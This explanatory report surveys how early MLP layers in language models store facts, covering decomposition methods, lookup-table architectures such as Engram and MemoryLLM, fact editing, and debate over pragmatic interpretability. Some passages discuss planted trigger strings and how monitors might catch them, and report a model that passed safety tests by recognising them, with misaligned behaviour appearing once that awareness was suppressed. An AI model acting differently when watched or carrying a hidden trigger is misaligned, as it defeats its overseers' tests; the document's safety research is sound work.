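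In the princess sentence, six subcomponents were enough to give "her" a probability of 0.895 without the adversary, compared with 0.586 in the full model. Under adversarial removals, the probability with those six fell below 0.0005, while a set of 150 subcomponents still gave "her" a probability of 0.443. So a handful of parts can produce the right answer, but the model uses many more to keep other computations from interfering. Small circuits found by ordinary ablation may look sparse because that test also misses these additional parts.

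The second network, which determines which subcomponents matter, also contains some hidden complexity. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as in the model it helps to explain. It can also use later tokens in the text, which the model itself can't. Although the subcomponents may be simple, nobody has given an equally simple account of when each one matters.

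The method doesn't find the same parts each time. Bushnaq and colleagues ran it from different random starting points and matched each subcomponent with its closest counterpart in another run. The average cosine similarity was about 0.5 for the vectors u and v separately and 0.28 for whole subcomponents. Both values are well above those for untrained subcomponents, but ordinary transcoders scored 0.81 on their output vectors. The researchers suggest that a network may have many equally valid decompositions. If so, one can't treat the 3,709 live subcomponents as a list of the layer's true parts.

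For the lookup of names, the method's most serious gap is that it splits the matrices on either side of the neurons but doesn't describe the nonlinear step the neurons perform between them. A complete list of subcomponents might include one that detects "Michael" and another that detects "Jordan" without explaining how the layer distinguishes Michael Jordan from Michael Smith. The researchers roughly measured how often subcomponents in the first MLP layer strongly affect the same neurons at the same time. Most pairs hardly interacted, and many of the exceptions involved either related subcomponents or a few that interact with almost everything. This is encouraging, but it doesn't yet explain any particular combination.

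### Rewriting one subcomponent

If a subcomponent really has a specific role, changing it by hand should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues chose one in the output matrix of the MLP in layer 2 that is active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but not on colons elsewhere. They kept its input vector v and replaced its output vector u with one that promotes the letter "o":

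W′ = W − (u + αô)vᵀ

Here ô is the direction that raises the score of "o", and α sets the strength of the edit. This subcomponent's input is negative when it is active, so the minus sign cancels that negative. After the edit, the model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

The researchers compared the edit with LoRA adapters trained to have the same effect. An adapter trained on 947 examples changed the rest of the model's behaviour less than the hand edit. One trained on 10 examples did better on nearby text but worse on text in general. The hand edit needed no training examples of its own, though the decomposition it relied on took 400,000 training steps.

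This is better evidence than a label, because the researchers predicted the effect of changing particular weights. But they chose a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated subcomponents, and the edit is in the third of four layers. A comparable test for early layers would be to rewrite a subcomponent so that the model gives a different sport for one athlete but not for any others.

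### Sorting weights by how often they matter

Goodfire's work on loss curvature also divides weight matrices into rank-one pieces, but it calculates them instead of training them. It uses a curvature approximation called K-FAC, which finds one set of perpendicular directions from the layer's inputs and another from the gradients at its outputs. Each pairing of an input direction with an output direction gives a rank-one piece. The piece's estimated curvature is the average squared input along its input direction times the average squared gradient along its output direction. The method then sets the pieces with the lowest curvature to zero.

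The averages explain why memorised content tends to have low curvature. An input direction with strength 1 on half of all tokens, and 0 on the rest, has an average square of 0.5. A direction with strength 1 only when a text mentions a particular athlete, perhaps once in 10,000 tokens, has an average square of 0.0001. The second direction will usually have much lower curvature, even if the model depends on it completely for that athlete.

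After the edit, accuracy on reciting memorised text fell to between 3 and 16 per cent of its original level, while logical reasoning stayed the same or improved slightly. The edit also suppressed famous quotations that were not used in calculating it, and did this much more effectively than a method trained to forget specific texts. Arithmetic and factual recall also got worse, though less than recitation. In one maths problem, the edited model still reasoned correctly but got the final sum wrong.

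In a more controlled test, Goodfire trained image classifiers on data in which 10 per cent of the labels were random. The edit reduced the share of random labels that the model reproduced from 81.6 to 3.5 per cent, and raised the share of those images that it labelled correctly from 10.5 to 66.5 per cent. So the weights that stored the random labels were at least partly separate from those used to recognise the images.

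The damage to arithmetic shows that the method doesn't isolate memorisation. It removes whatever the model rarely uses, which could include a rule that applies to few inputs. The result is also not specific to early layers. Goodfire chose where to edit by testing on a small set of text the model was known to have memorised, and reports that memorised content has a similar signature wherever the model stores it.

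## Models built with explicit lookup tables

If early MLP layers act as lookup tables, replacing them with real tables should do little harm. Since 2025, several groups have trained language models in which tables do some of the computation that MLP layers normally do. They did this mainly for efficiency. The tokens alone determine which rows the model needs, so a computer can keep the tables in cheap memory and fetch a few rows in advance.

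These experiments can support the lookup view only indirectly. The groups trained their models with the tables already in place, so the other layers could adapt to them. A good result shows that a table is sufficient under those conditions. It doesn't show that an ordinary MLP layer acts as a lookup table, because a table could also replace a layer that follows a rule, such as one that adds small numbers. Poor results are ambiguous too, because training may have failed to fill the table properly. For example, a rare token's row changes only when that token appears in the training text.

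### How large the tables would be

For Pythia 2.8B, a table with one output vector per token would be 50,000 times smaller than the table of all token pairs considered earlier.

| Storage for one layer | Calculation | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| One row per token | 50,000 × 2,560 | 128 million |
| One row per pair of tokens | 50,000² × 2,560 | 6.4 trillion |
| Pythia's MLP layer | 2 × 2,560 × 10,240 | 52 million |

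The MLP layer is smaller than even the token table, yet it produces an output for every pair by using the same weights for all of them. Hashing also saves space. It keeps the table but fixes the number of rows, so different pairs have to share rows.

### One row per token

Jie, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Lookup Experts*, started from the mixture-of-experts design, in which a layer has several MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. In their version, MoLE, all the experts contribute, but they receive the token's original embedding e instead of the stream x:

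output = MLP(x) + g₁(x) E₁(e) + … + g_N(x) E_N(e)

The router's weights g and one ordinary MLP still depend on the context, but the experts E depend only on the token. After training, one can therefore run each expert once on every token in the vocabulary, store the results and discard the expert. The converted model gives the same outputs as the original.

Jie and colleagues put such tables in every layer and compared these models with ordinary ones that need the same computation per token. With four experts per layer, average accuracy on eight benchmarks rose from 38.8 to 40.8 per cent in a model with 160 million active parameters, and from 44.3 to 47.4 per cent in one with a billion. Each layer also kept a full-sized ordinary MLP, so these gains show that adding tables to an MLP is useful but not that tables can replace it.

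One of their ablations comes closer to a replacement. Two versions of the small model had the same parameters and differed only in whether the four experts received the residual stream or the token's embedding. Using the embedding, which carries no context, lowered the average score from 41.5 to 40.8 per cent. The drop would have been larger without one set of yes-or-no questions, on which the score rose by 2.7 points. The average on the other seven benchmarks fell by about 1.2 points. A follow-up, *Mixture of Lookup Key-Value Experts* (2025), notes that the stored vectors contain no contextual information and reports better results with a gate on the experts' outputs.

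Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryLLM*, removed the context from every MLP layer. Each layer of their model computes:

next x = x + Attention(x) + MLP(x₀)

Here x₀ is the token's embedding. Pythia's first MLP layer works this way, and MemoryLLM extends this to all 24 layers. After training on 50 billion tokens, a version with 737 million parameters had a perplexity of 22.1 on web text, compared with 19.7 for an ordinary model of the same size and 23.2 for an ordinary model with 265 million parameters, which is about as large as MemoryLLM without its tables. So the tables contribute a good deal, but they don't fully make up for the loss of context.

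The researchers recovered most of that loss by restoring some access to context. They moved three eighths of the MLP parameters into a module that reads the stream, which they describe as linear, and left the rest as a token table. With 1.2 billion parameters and 150 billion training tokens, this hybrid performed nearly as well as an ordinary model of the same total size. More than half of the MLP parameters can therefore serve as a token table with little loss in performance, at least when the model is trained that way from the start.

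None of this tests how models look up an athlete's sport. At the token "Jordan", every MLP layer in MemoryLLM gives the same output whether or not the previous token was "Michael". If the model can recall Michael Jordan's sport, its attention layers must combine the first and last names. Attention could do this because it is also nonlinear, but the mechanism would differ from the one in Pythia.

### Structure inside a known table

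MemoryLLM's first MLP layer is designed as a lookup table over tokens, so it is a good place to check whether such a layer's internals can be interpretable. Jaiswal and colleagues recorded how strongly each of about 128,000 tokens activated each neuron in that layer, then grouped tokens with similar patterns. The groups were often meaningful, such as punctuation marks, personal names and places, which shows that tokens with similar meanings tend to activate the same neurons.

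This weakens the argument that because the layer is a lookup table, its weights contain nothing to interpret. However, the groups may come largely from the embeddings. If the vectors for "Paris" and "London" are already similar, almost any MLP will respond to them similarly, even one with random weights.

MoLE's lookup tables have a shorter description than a list of their entries. In the smallest model, each expert's table has 38.4 million numbers, but the expert that produced it has only 4.7 million weights. The experts also depend on the token embeddings, which hold another 38.4 million numbers, but all the experts in all 12 layers share those. A wider expert could produce a less regular table of the same size, but when Jie and colleagues made the experts four times as wide, average accuracy went from 41.9 to 41.7 per cent. This suggests that what the model needs to store about different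 tokens has much in common, though eight benchmarks may be too noisy to reveal the benefit of less regular tables.

Some evidence also suggests that these tables store knowledge. When Jaiswal and colleagues halved the output of every MLP layer in a MemoryLLM model, accuracy on easy science questions fell from 51.6 to 31.7 per cent, while accuracy on questions about everyday physical situations fell only from 70.2 to 68.0 per cent. These drops are not quite comparable because the science questions usually have four options and the physical ones have two. After adjusting for guessing, the model lost about three quarters of its accuracy above chance on the science questions and about a tenth on the physical ones.

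### A table inside the layer

A table can also replace only part of an MLP layer. In a SwiGLU layer, the matrix that supplies the numbers the gate multiplies is called the up-projection. Sadhukhan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *STEM*, replaced the up-projection with a table that has one row per token. A row holds one number for each neuron, and the gate still adjusts these numbers to the context:

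STEM(x, t) = W_down(SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ U[t])

Here U[t] is the row for token t, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and SiLU is the gate's nonlinearity. Training sets each row directly, whereas MLPs generate the tables in MoLE and MemoryLLM.

The table shows results for models based on a 350-million-parameter design, all trained on 100 billion tokens.

| Version | Average accuracy | Computation per token (GFLOPs) | Total parameters |
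|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 49.7% | 0.74 | 0.37 billion |
| Up-projection tables in a third of layers | 50.9% | 0.70 | 1.14 billion |
| Up-projection tables in half of layers | 54.2% | 0.67 | 1.85 billion |
| Up-projection tables in all layers but the first | 53.4% | 0.60 | 3.25 billion |
| Gate tables in a third of layers | 49.1% | 0.70 | 1.14 billion |

Models with up-projection tables did better with less computation, but they also had three to nine times as many parameters. The extra parameters may explain much of the gain, because a mixture-of-experts model with 1.22 billion parameters, which assigned experts by token, scored 50.6 per cent, close to the comparable STEM model's 50.9 per cent. In a larger comparison, based on a one-billion-parameter design and a trillion training tokens, tables in a third of the layers raised the average from 55.8 to 56.6 per cent.

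Replacing the gate instead left the small model slightly worse than the ordinary one. Sadhukhan and colleagues explain that the gate has to respond to the context, which a fixed table row can't do. They spaced the tables evenly through the network, and even the version with the most tables kept its first MLP layer, so we can learn little about early layers in particular from their results.

The rows are easy to edit. When the researchers gave the model "The capital of Spain is" but replaced Spain's row with Germany's in every layer with a table, its prediction changed from "Madrid" to "Berlin". For names with several tokens, they could replace each original row with the average of the rows for the new name's tokens. This worked for countries and American states, whose names usually contain at least one distinctive token. It would be less likely to work for Michael Jordan, whose name has no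 such token.

### Token identity at every depth

An ordinary transformer looks up a token's embedding once, at the input, and later layers depend on whatever survives of it in the stream. Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, argue that MLP layers then struggle to tell similar tokens apart. Suppose the streams of two tokens differ by δ, the MLP can magnify a difference by at most L, and the correct outputs are C apart. At least one of the two outputs must then be wrong by:

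(C − Lδ) / 2

With δ = 0.1, L = 5 and C = 2, the error is at least 0.75. A table has no such minimum error because its independent rows can give any two tokens completely different outputs. This is a real difference between an MLP layer and a table, but how much it matters in practice is less clear because L need not be small.

TIDE gives the model several token tables. Every layer adds a mixture of their rows to the residual stream, alongside the output of its ordinary MLP. The layer uses the context to choose the mixture, and one option is to add nothing. With 24 tables, a one-billion-parameter model averaged 63.7 per cent on eight benchmarks, compared with 61.4 per cent without them. In a version with eight tables, the loss fell by 0.70 on the rarest tenth of tokens but by only 0.07 on the most common tenth.

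TIDE leaves all the MLP layers in place, so it can't show that tables could replace any of them. But it suggests that information about the current token is useful well beyond the early layers. The tables increased the distance between the residual streams of easily confused tokens, such as "their" and "there", mainly in the middle and late layers. Early layers may benefit less because they are close to the embedding, which already identifies the token.

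### Tables for short sequences

The designs above all look up single tokens, whereas Google DeepMind's claim concerns names that span several. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, describe a closer match called Engram, developed at DeepSeek and Peking University. It works as follows:

1. Merge tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters. This shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23 per cent.
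2. Take the last two tokens, and separately the last three. For each sequence, eight hash functions convert the token numbers into row numbers in eight different tables.
3. Join the 16 rows into one vector, e.
4. Compare e with the stream to get a gate between 0 and 1. Multiply a linear map of e by this gate, mix in a little from nearby positions, and add the result to the stream.

The gate is:

gate = σ(norm(x) · norm(Ke) / √d)

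K is a learned matrix, norm rescales a vector, d is the width of the stream, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the stored vector doesn't fit the context, the gate should be close to 0.

Using eight tables helps the model distinguish sequences that share a row in one of them. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a much larger model whose tables have about 16 million rows each. With the 2.5 billion pairs of a vocabulary like Pythia's, about 156 pairs would share each row. But two pairs that share a row in one table have only a one in 16 million chance of sharing a row in any given other table, so their joined vectors will almost always differ. This design is an explicit hash and lookup, with a fixed hash instead of a learned one. Even with shared rows, the tables take up 196 billion parameters, partly because they also cover sequences of three and four tokens.

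To compare models of equal size, Cheng and colleagues took a 30-layer mixture-of-experts model with 26.7 billion parameters and cut the number of routed experts per layer from 72 to 55. They used the freed parameters for Engram tables at layers 2 and 15 and kept computation per token the same.

| Measure | Experts only | With Engram |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 1.634 | 1.622 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4% | 60.4% |
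| BBH (reasoning tasks) | 50.9% | 55.9% |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 48.8% | 50.7% |
| PopQA (questions about named entities) | 19.2% | 19.4% |

The gains are smallest in the last two rows, where one would expect the largest if the tables mainly helped the model store more facts. Yet the model clearly does keep facts in its tables. Switching them off after training left the model with only 29 per cent of its score on TriviaQA, but 93 per cent of its score on a test of reading comprehension. Many facts seem to have moved from the experts to the tables without the total increasing much.

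In smaller models, the researchers varied how they split the spare parameters between experts and tables. The models did best with 20 to 25 per cent in tables. With about 60 per cent in tables, the loss was still about the same as with experts alone, so tables can take over a large share of what experts do. With more than that in tables, the models got worse.

### Where a table helps most

In their experiment most relevant to early layers, Cheng and colleagues added a single Engram module with 1.6 billion parameters to a 12-layer model and trained versions with the module at different layers. The loss was 1.808 without the module and lowest, at 1.770, with it at layer 2. Layer 1 was worse than layer 2, and the benefit shrank as the module moved deeper.

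One would expect this if early layers normally assemble words and names, because a table placed in a later layer would repeat work the model had already done. The researchers think layer 1 is too early because no attention layer has run yet, so the gate has no context. The missing context would matter for names that several well-known people share.

A simpler explanation for part of the pattern is that any useful information helps more near the input, because more layers can then use it. One could test this by adding an ordinary MLP that uses a similar amount of compute at each depth and checking whether its benefit shrinks with depth in the same way. The module was also added to the existing layers, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a table replaced an early MLP layer in an otherwise unchanged model.

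Later models add little to this evidence. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also has its tables at layers 2 and 15, but the paper *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* says they were placed there to balance memory use during training. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) describes Engram layers in a Qwen model, so the design has spread beyond DeepSeek.

### What the tables take over from early layers

Cheng and colleagues argue that ordinary models use several layers to rebuild information they could instead get from a table in one step. They reproduce an example from earlier work in which a model processes the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales". The representation at the last token is of Wales the country in layers 1 and 2, of a royal title by layer 4, and of Diana herself only at layer 6.

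To see whether Engram shortens this process, they compared the 26.7-billion-parameter models layer by layer. One test applies the model's final step to the stream at each layer, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. With Engram, these early predictions were closer to the final ones, especially in the first layers. But a table of short sequences can also store which token usually comes next, and that would improve early predictions even if the model hadn't assembled any names.

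The second test is more specific to names. It measured how similarly the two models arrange many named entities relative to one another, using the stream at each entity's last token. Layer 5 of the Engram model was most similar to about layer 12 of the ordinary model, which supports the idea that the table saves the model some work on names. However, layer 12 is 40 per cent of the way through the network, so the table may save work well beyond detokenization.

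The gates are also consistent with this account. They open at the ends of phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "the Milky Way", although the researchers chose to display the gates that best matched such patterns.

The athletes from *Fact Finding* would allow a sharper test. If Engram takes over assembling names, a probe should find Michael Jordan's sport in the residual stream right after the first table. Mean-ablating the next few MLP layers should then reduce recall much less than it does in a model without tables.

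## Whether early layers are worth decoding

Interpretability researchers have three options for early MLP layers. They can treat the layers as black boxes and only compare the model's behavior with and without them. They can study the vectors the layers add to the residual stream, mainly with probes and sparse autoencoders. Or they can try to decode the weights to explain how the layers get from "Michael" and "Jordan" to basketball.

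| Option | A question it can answer | A question it can't answer |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the layers closed | Does the model name the right sport, and does it fail without these layers? | What else does the model know about the athlete? |
| Study the vectors | Which attributes can later layers read at "Jordan", and which do they use? | Which weights would have to change to alter only his sport? |
| Decode the weights | How do the layers tell Michael Jordan from Michael Smith? | Will later layers use his sport in a particular answer? |

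Nanda and colleagues recommend studying the vectors and treating the weights as a closed submodule. They doubt that sparse autoencoders would explain the weights, because the value of a feature spread over a whole layer of Pythia depends on about 10,000 nonlinear steps.

### The case for leaving the weights closed

Google DeepMind's team thinks interpretability should answer useful questions about a model's behaviour, especially about alignment, or whether the model pursues the goals its developers intended. The team expects most of the relevant computation to happen in middle and late layers. For example, a model that plans to mislead a user may draw on facts about the user's employer. To detect the plan, a researcher needs to know how the model uses those facts, not how it retrieved them.

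The team adds that the residual stream at a name hardly depends on earlier text, so the early MLP layers can do little there except add facts. This argument is reasonable for names but less so for punctuation and common words, where the team found that early layers use wider context. The claim about middle and late layers is an expectation that the athlete experiments didn't test.

LawrenceC, a reader of the series, similarly hoped that researchers might recognise the circuits that use the facts behind a dangerous capability, even if they can never list all those facts or explain how the model stores them.

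The effort required also matters. The project took the equivalent of six to seven months of one person's full-time work, and by the end the team had "essentially given up" on it. The hypotheses it tested came largely from Nanda's intuitions, and the team says many others are possible. Half a year of one person's work is not much for a major unsolved problem, so the failure is better evidence about the methods of 2023 than about what the weights contain.

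The team admits that its failure makes fully reverse-engineering a model seem less achievable, and that failing at any one task should make people more pessimistic about the next. It is not much more pessimistic about whether interpretability is useful, because researchers could still explain the most important parts of a model and leave many smaller ones unexplained. That works as long as people only need to know what the unexplained parts output.

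In a review written in about December 2024, Nanda still thought the project had been a good idea to try, but called the results fairly negative. He had become mostly convinced, partly because of other evidence, that researchers should pursue other approaches, such as transcoders. He thought that the project had taken much too long and that little work had built on it. The review is a useful record of how the team's priorities changed, but it adds no new evidence about early layers and predates the 2026 studies of memorising networks.

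### The case for decoding them

The 2026 study of random pairs predicts that memorised facts make up much of the information in a language model's weights. If that is right, the weights of an MLP layer largely store facts, and it is hard to tell which of them implement a rule.

A reader asked the researchers whether they wanted understanding to help them store new facts, remove facts cleanly, or find the facts in a layer that also contains other structure. One researcher wanted all three but cared most about finding the facts, because knowing how facts tend to look in weights would make the weights less confusing.

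For example, suppose a layer's output matrix is the sum of 10,000 terms that each store a fact and one term that implements a rule. Someone who could identify the fact terms could subtract them and examine the rule. This would be easy in the memory that Garcia and colleagues built by hand, but a trained layer may not store facts as separate terms. The 2026 researchers don't assume a clean division between facts and general circuits.

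The argument also depends on how much of a real model consists of memorised facts, and the researchers say what they expect but don't measure it. Finding the facts also may not require decoding them. Goodfire's loss-curvature method partly separates memorised content from shared computation without explaining how either works. But the method also damaged arithmetic, so a better account of how models store facts might help researchers decide which weights to keep.

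### Removing and editing a fact

Suppose a developer has to remove a person's home address from a model whose early layers have not been decoded. Training the model not to reveal the address might only hide it. A researcher who studies the activation vectors could find the direction that represents the address and delete it from the residual stream whenever the person's name appears, but anyone with a copy of the weights could skip the deletion.

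Sparse autoencoders haven't solved this problem. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) reports poor results from using them for unlearning, which means making a model lose specific knowledge. Removing individual neurons can also fall short. In an earlier study of "knowledge neurons", removing the neurons identified for a fact lowered the probability of the correct answer by only about 40 per cent, which would take a probability of 90 per cent down to 54 per cent.

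If the weights were decoded, a developer could delete a named person's address and check that no other part of the model restores it. Neither hand-built memories nor parameter decomposition has yet made this possible in an ordinary language model.

Changing an answer requires much less understanding. Meng and colleagues' rank-one edits change answers without decoding the layer, although the model may still store the old fact. The Bau Lab's *Factual Association* reports that such edits worked for some facts but often missed part of the association, so the changes were incomplete or had unintended effects. The hand edit of an emoticon subcomponent shows that a decomposition can guide a change to particular weights, but that task was much simpler than changing one athlete's sport.

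### What a successful edit shows

In about November 2024, a reader named Roger Dearnaley suggested using edits to find out how Pythia stores facts. His proposal was roughly as follows:

1. Freeze the attention layers and start from the existing weights of MLP layers 2 to 6.
2. Train these layers on the athletes' names and sports, with more copies for famous athletes, but change one athlete's sport.
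3. Penalise changes to the weights, so that training alters as little as possible.
4. See which weights and neurons changed most, then repeat this for the same athlete and for others.

Dearnaley expected the changes to show how widely the layers spread each fact, and to distinguish single-step detokenization from hashing and other schemes.

Nanda replied that the proposal resembled Meng and colleagues' method, which he said inserts "louder facts that drown out the old ones". An experimenter who trains a model to give a new answer can't tell whether the training rewrote the old fact or added something elsewhere to cancel it.

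For example, suppose MLP layer 3 adds 5 to basketball's score. An edit could make layer 3 add 5 to baseball's score instead. Another edit could leave layer 3 alone and make layer 6 subtract 5 from basketball's score and add 5 to baseball's. The final scores would be the same, but in the second case the changed weights never stored the original fact.

Experiments support Nanda's objection. The Bau Lab reports that researchers can change a fact by editing weights far from where causal tracing locates it. Causal tracing corrupts a prompt, then restores one activation at a time to see which ones bring back the answer. Dearnaley's penalty would favour small changes, but the smallest change that produces a new answer needn't be in the weights where the model stored the old one.

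A probe could resolve part of this ambiguity. If it still decodes basketball after layer 3 of the edited model and stops doing so only after layer 6, the edit probably cancelled the old fact. If it decodes baseball from layer 3 onwards, the edit at least acted where the model retrieves the sport. The probe would help identify the layer, but not the weights within it.

### Facts nobody thought to ask about

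Prompts and probes only test for facts that someone has thought of. Sparse autoencoders are more useful here because they can find features nobody thought to test for. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls them a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery and notes that they revealed features that represent whether a model knows facts about an entity. But finding some unexpected features doesn't show that there are no others.

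Nanda and colleagues concede that, without understanding the mechanism, it may be hard to verify that one has found every fact the MLP layers add. They suggest measuring how much of the model's performance on representative text the known facts account for. This would detect missing facts that matter often, but not those that rarely matter. If an unknown fact matters at one token in ten million, and leaving it out raises the loss there by 10, the average loss rises by only 0.000001.

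For two-token names, a researcher could try every input. The five MLP layers in the reduced Pythia model have about 262 million weights, so each input takes about 524 million arithmetic operations. Running all 2.5 billion pairs of tokens would take about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations, or less than four hours on a chip that performs 10¹⁴ operations per second. The same chip would need about 21 years for all three-token sequences and about a million years for all four-token sequences. After the four-hour run, the researcher would still need a way to recognise an unknown fact in the resulting vectors.

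In an online discussion, one researcher pointed out that someone who found a circuit for short phrases might be able to list the phrases by decoding the weights, without testing every possible sequence. The researcher also liked that this approach needs no dataset, so partly recovering the training text from the weights can confirm an explanation. The approach is slow, and the researcher warned that it may only work for the first few layers, but those are the layers this report considers.

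### Trigger strings

Someone who can add text to a model's training data might plant a trigger string that changes the model's behavior whenever it appears. A random string would be especially hard to find. LawrenceC wasn't sure how a sparse autoencoder could work for canary strings.

An autoencoder also learns from activations on a sample of text. If the trigger never appears in the sample, a feature for it would probably never be active, so nothing in training would lead the autoencoder to learn one. Trying every possible string is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 2.4 × 10⁵⁶ twelve-token sequences.

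Once someone uses the trigger, a developer may not need to understand the early layers. Later layers have to turn the string into a change in behaviour, and a monitor on those layers might detect the change without recognising the string. Monitoring of this kind fits Google DeepMind's recommendation well. To find the string before anyone uses it, a developer would have to search the training data or read the weights. Searching the data is much easier if the developer still has it and knows what a trigger would look like.

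### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

The disagreement about early layers is part of a wider one about how much of a model researchers need to understand. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview in September 2025, reported that Nanda considered the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability "probably dead". That December, Nanda announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability". The team now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress with proxy tasks, which are tests on current models that stand in for the real goal.

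The main example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in existing safety tests because it had become better at recognising them. When researchers subtracted a vector representing this awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. They did not need to know how the model's weights produced the vector. Nanda stresses that this simple method worked better than more complex ones.

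Decoding early layers looks unpromising by these standards. The team tries to find out within two weeks whether a direction is worth pursuing, and it wants a stronger justification for work on toy models because their quirks may not generalise. The athlete project took far longer than two weeks, and much of the later work on storing facts uses small networks.

However, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doesn't call for ambitious work to stop. It describes computation in superposition as a reasonable priority for people who expect future AI to be very different from current models, because the problem has stayed relevant for years and across architectures. Looking up athletes' sports was meant to be a case study of that problem.

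Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which he presents as a personal view. He compares it to using a debugger, which can reveal several mistaken assumptions at once, instead of adding print statements that each give a little information. He also argues that researchers who understand why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will fail on a new kind of model.

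Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible. Every existing method scores zero on his field's strictest tests, so researchers use weaker tests. His main evidence of progress comes from weight-sparse models, and he says randomly chosen neurons or connections in them are much less interpretable than those in the selected circuits. This supports further work on small models more than it supports decoding the early layers of large ones.

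One objection, made in a reply to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, is that AI systems absorb more of the world's detail than any person could hold in mind. Memorised facts are probably the clearest example. But a person could understand how early layers store and retrieve facts while keeping the list of facts in a file. The reply's other objection is that any answer about a model could be wrong if the model contains hidden structure elsewhere. This is harder to overcome. Even a complete account of the early layers couldn't show that a model lacks a particular fact, because other layers might store it.

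Judging research by its results on practical tasks also has a drawback. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if interpretability methods have to compete with easier methods that ignore a model's internals, only work that scores well will survive, whether or not it produces understanding. In fact editing, for example, Garcia and colleagues got a nearly perfect score simply by replacing a whole MLP layer.

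Goodfire, where one of the 2026 researchers works, is more hopeful, though it has a commercial interest in interpretability succeeding. Its *On Optimism for Interpretability* expresses confidence that researchers can build the tools to make AI systems understandable. The main doubt it raises is whether they can do so in time.

The two camps overlap a good deal. Nanda and Bushnaq both contributed to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), and Gao thanks Nanda for comments on his draft. Google DeepMind's team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, so the dispute is largely about how many researchers should do so.

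In 2023, Nanda and colleagues asked for concrete examples of practical tasks that interpretability can't do without explaining a computation in superposition. One example could be removing a fact so thoroughly that further training doesn't easily bring it back. To test this, researchers could delete the same fact from two copies of a model, using decoded weights for one and ordinary unlearning for the other. They could then train both on related text that doesn't state the fact and compare how quickly it returns.
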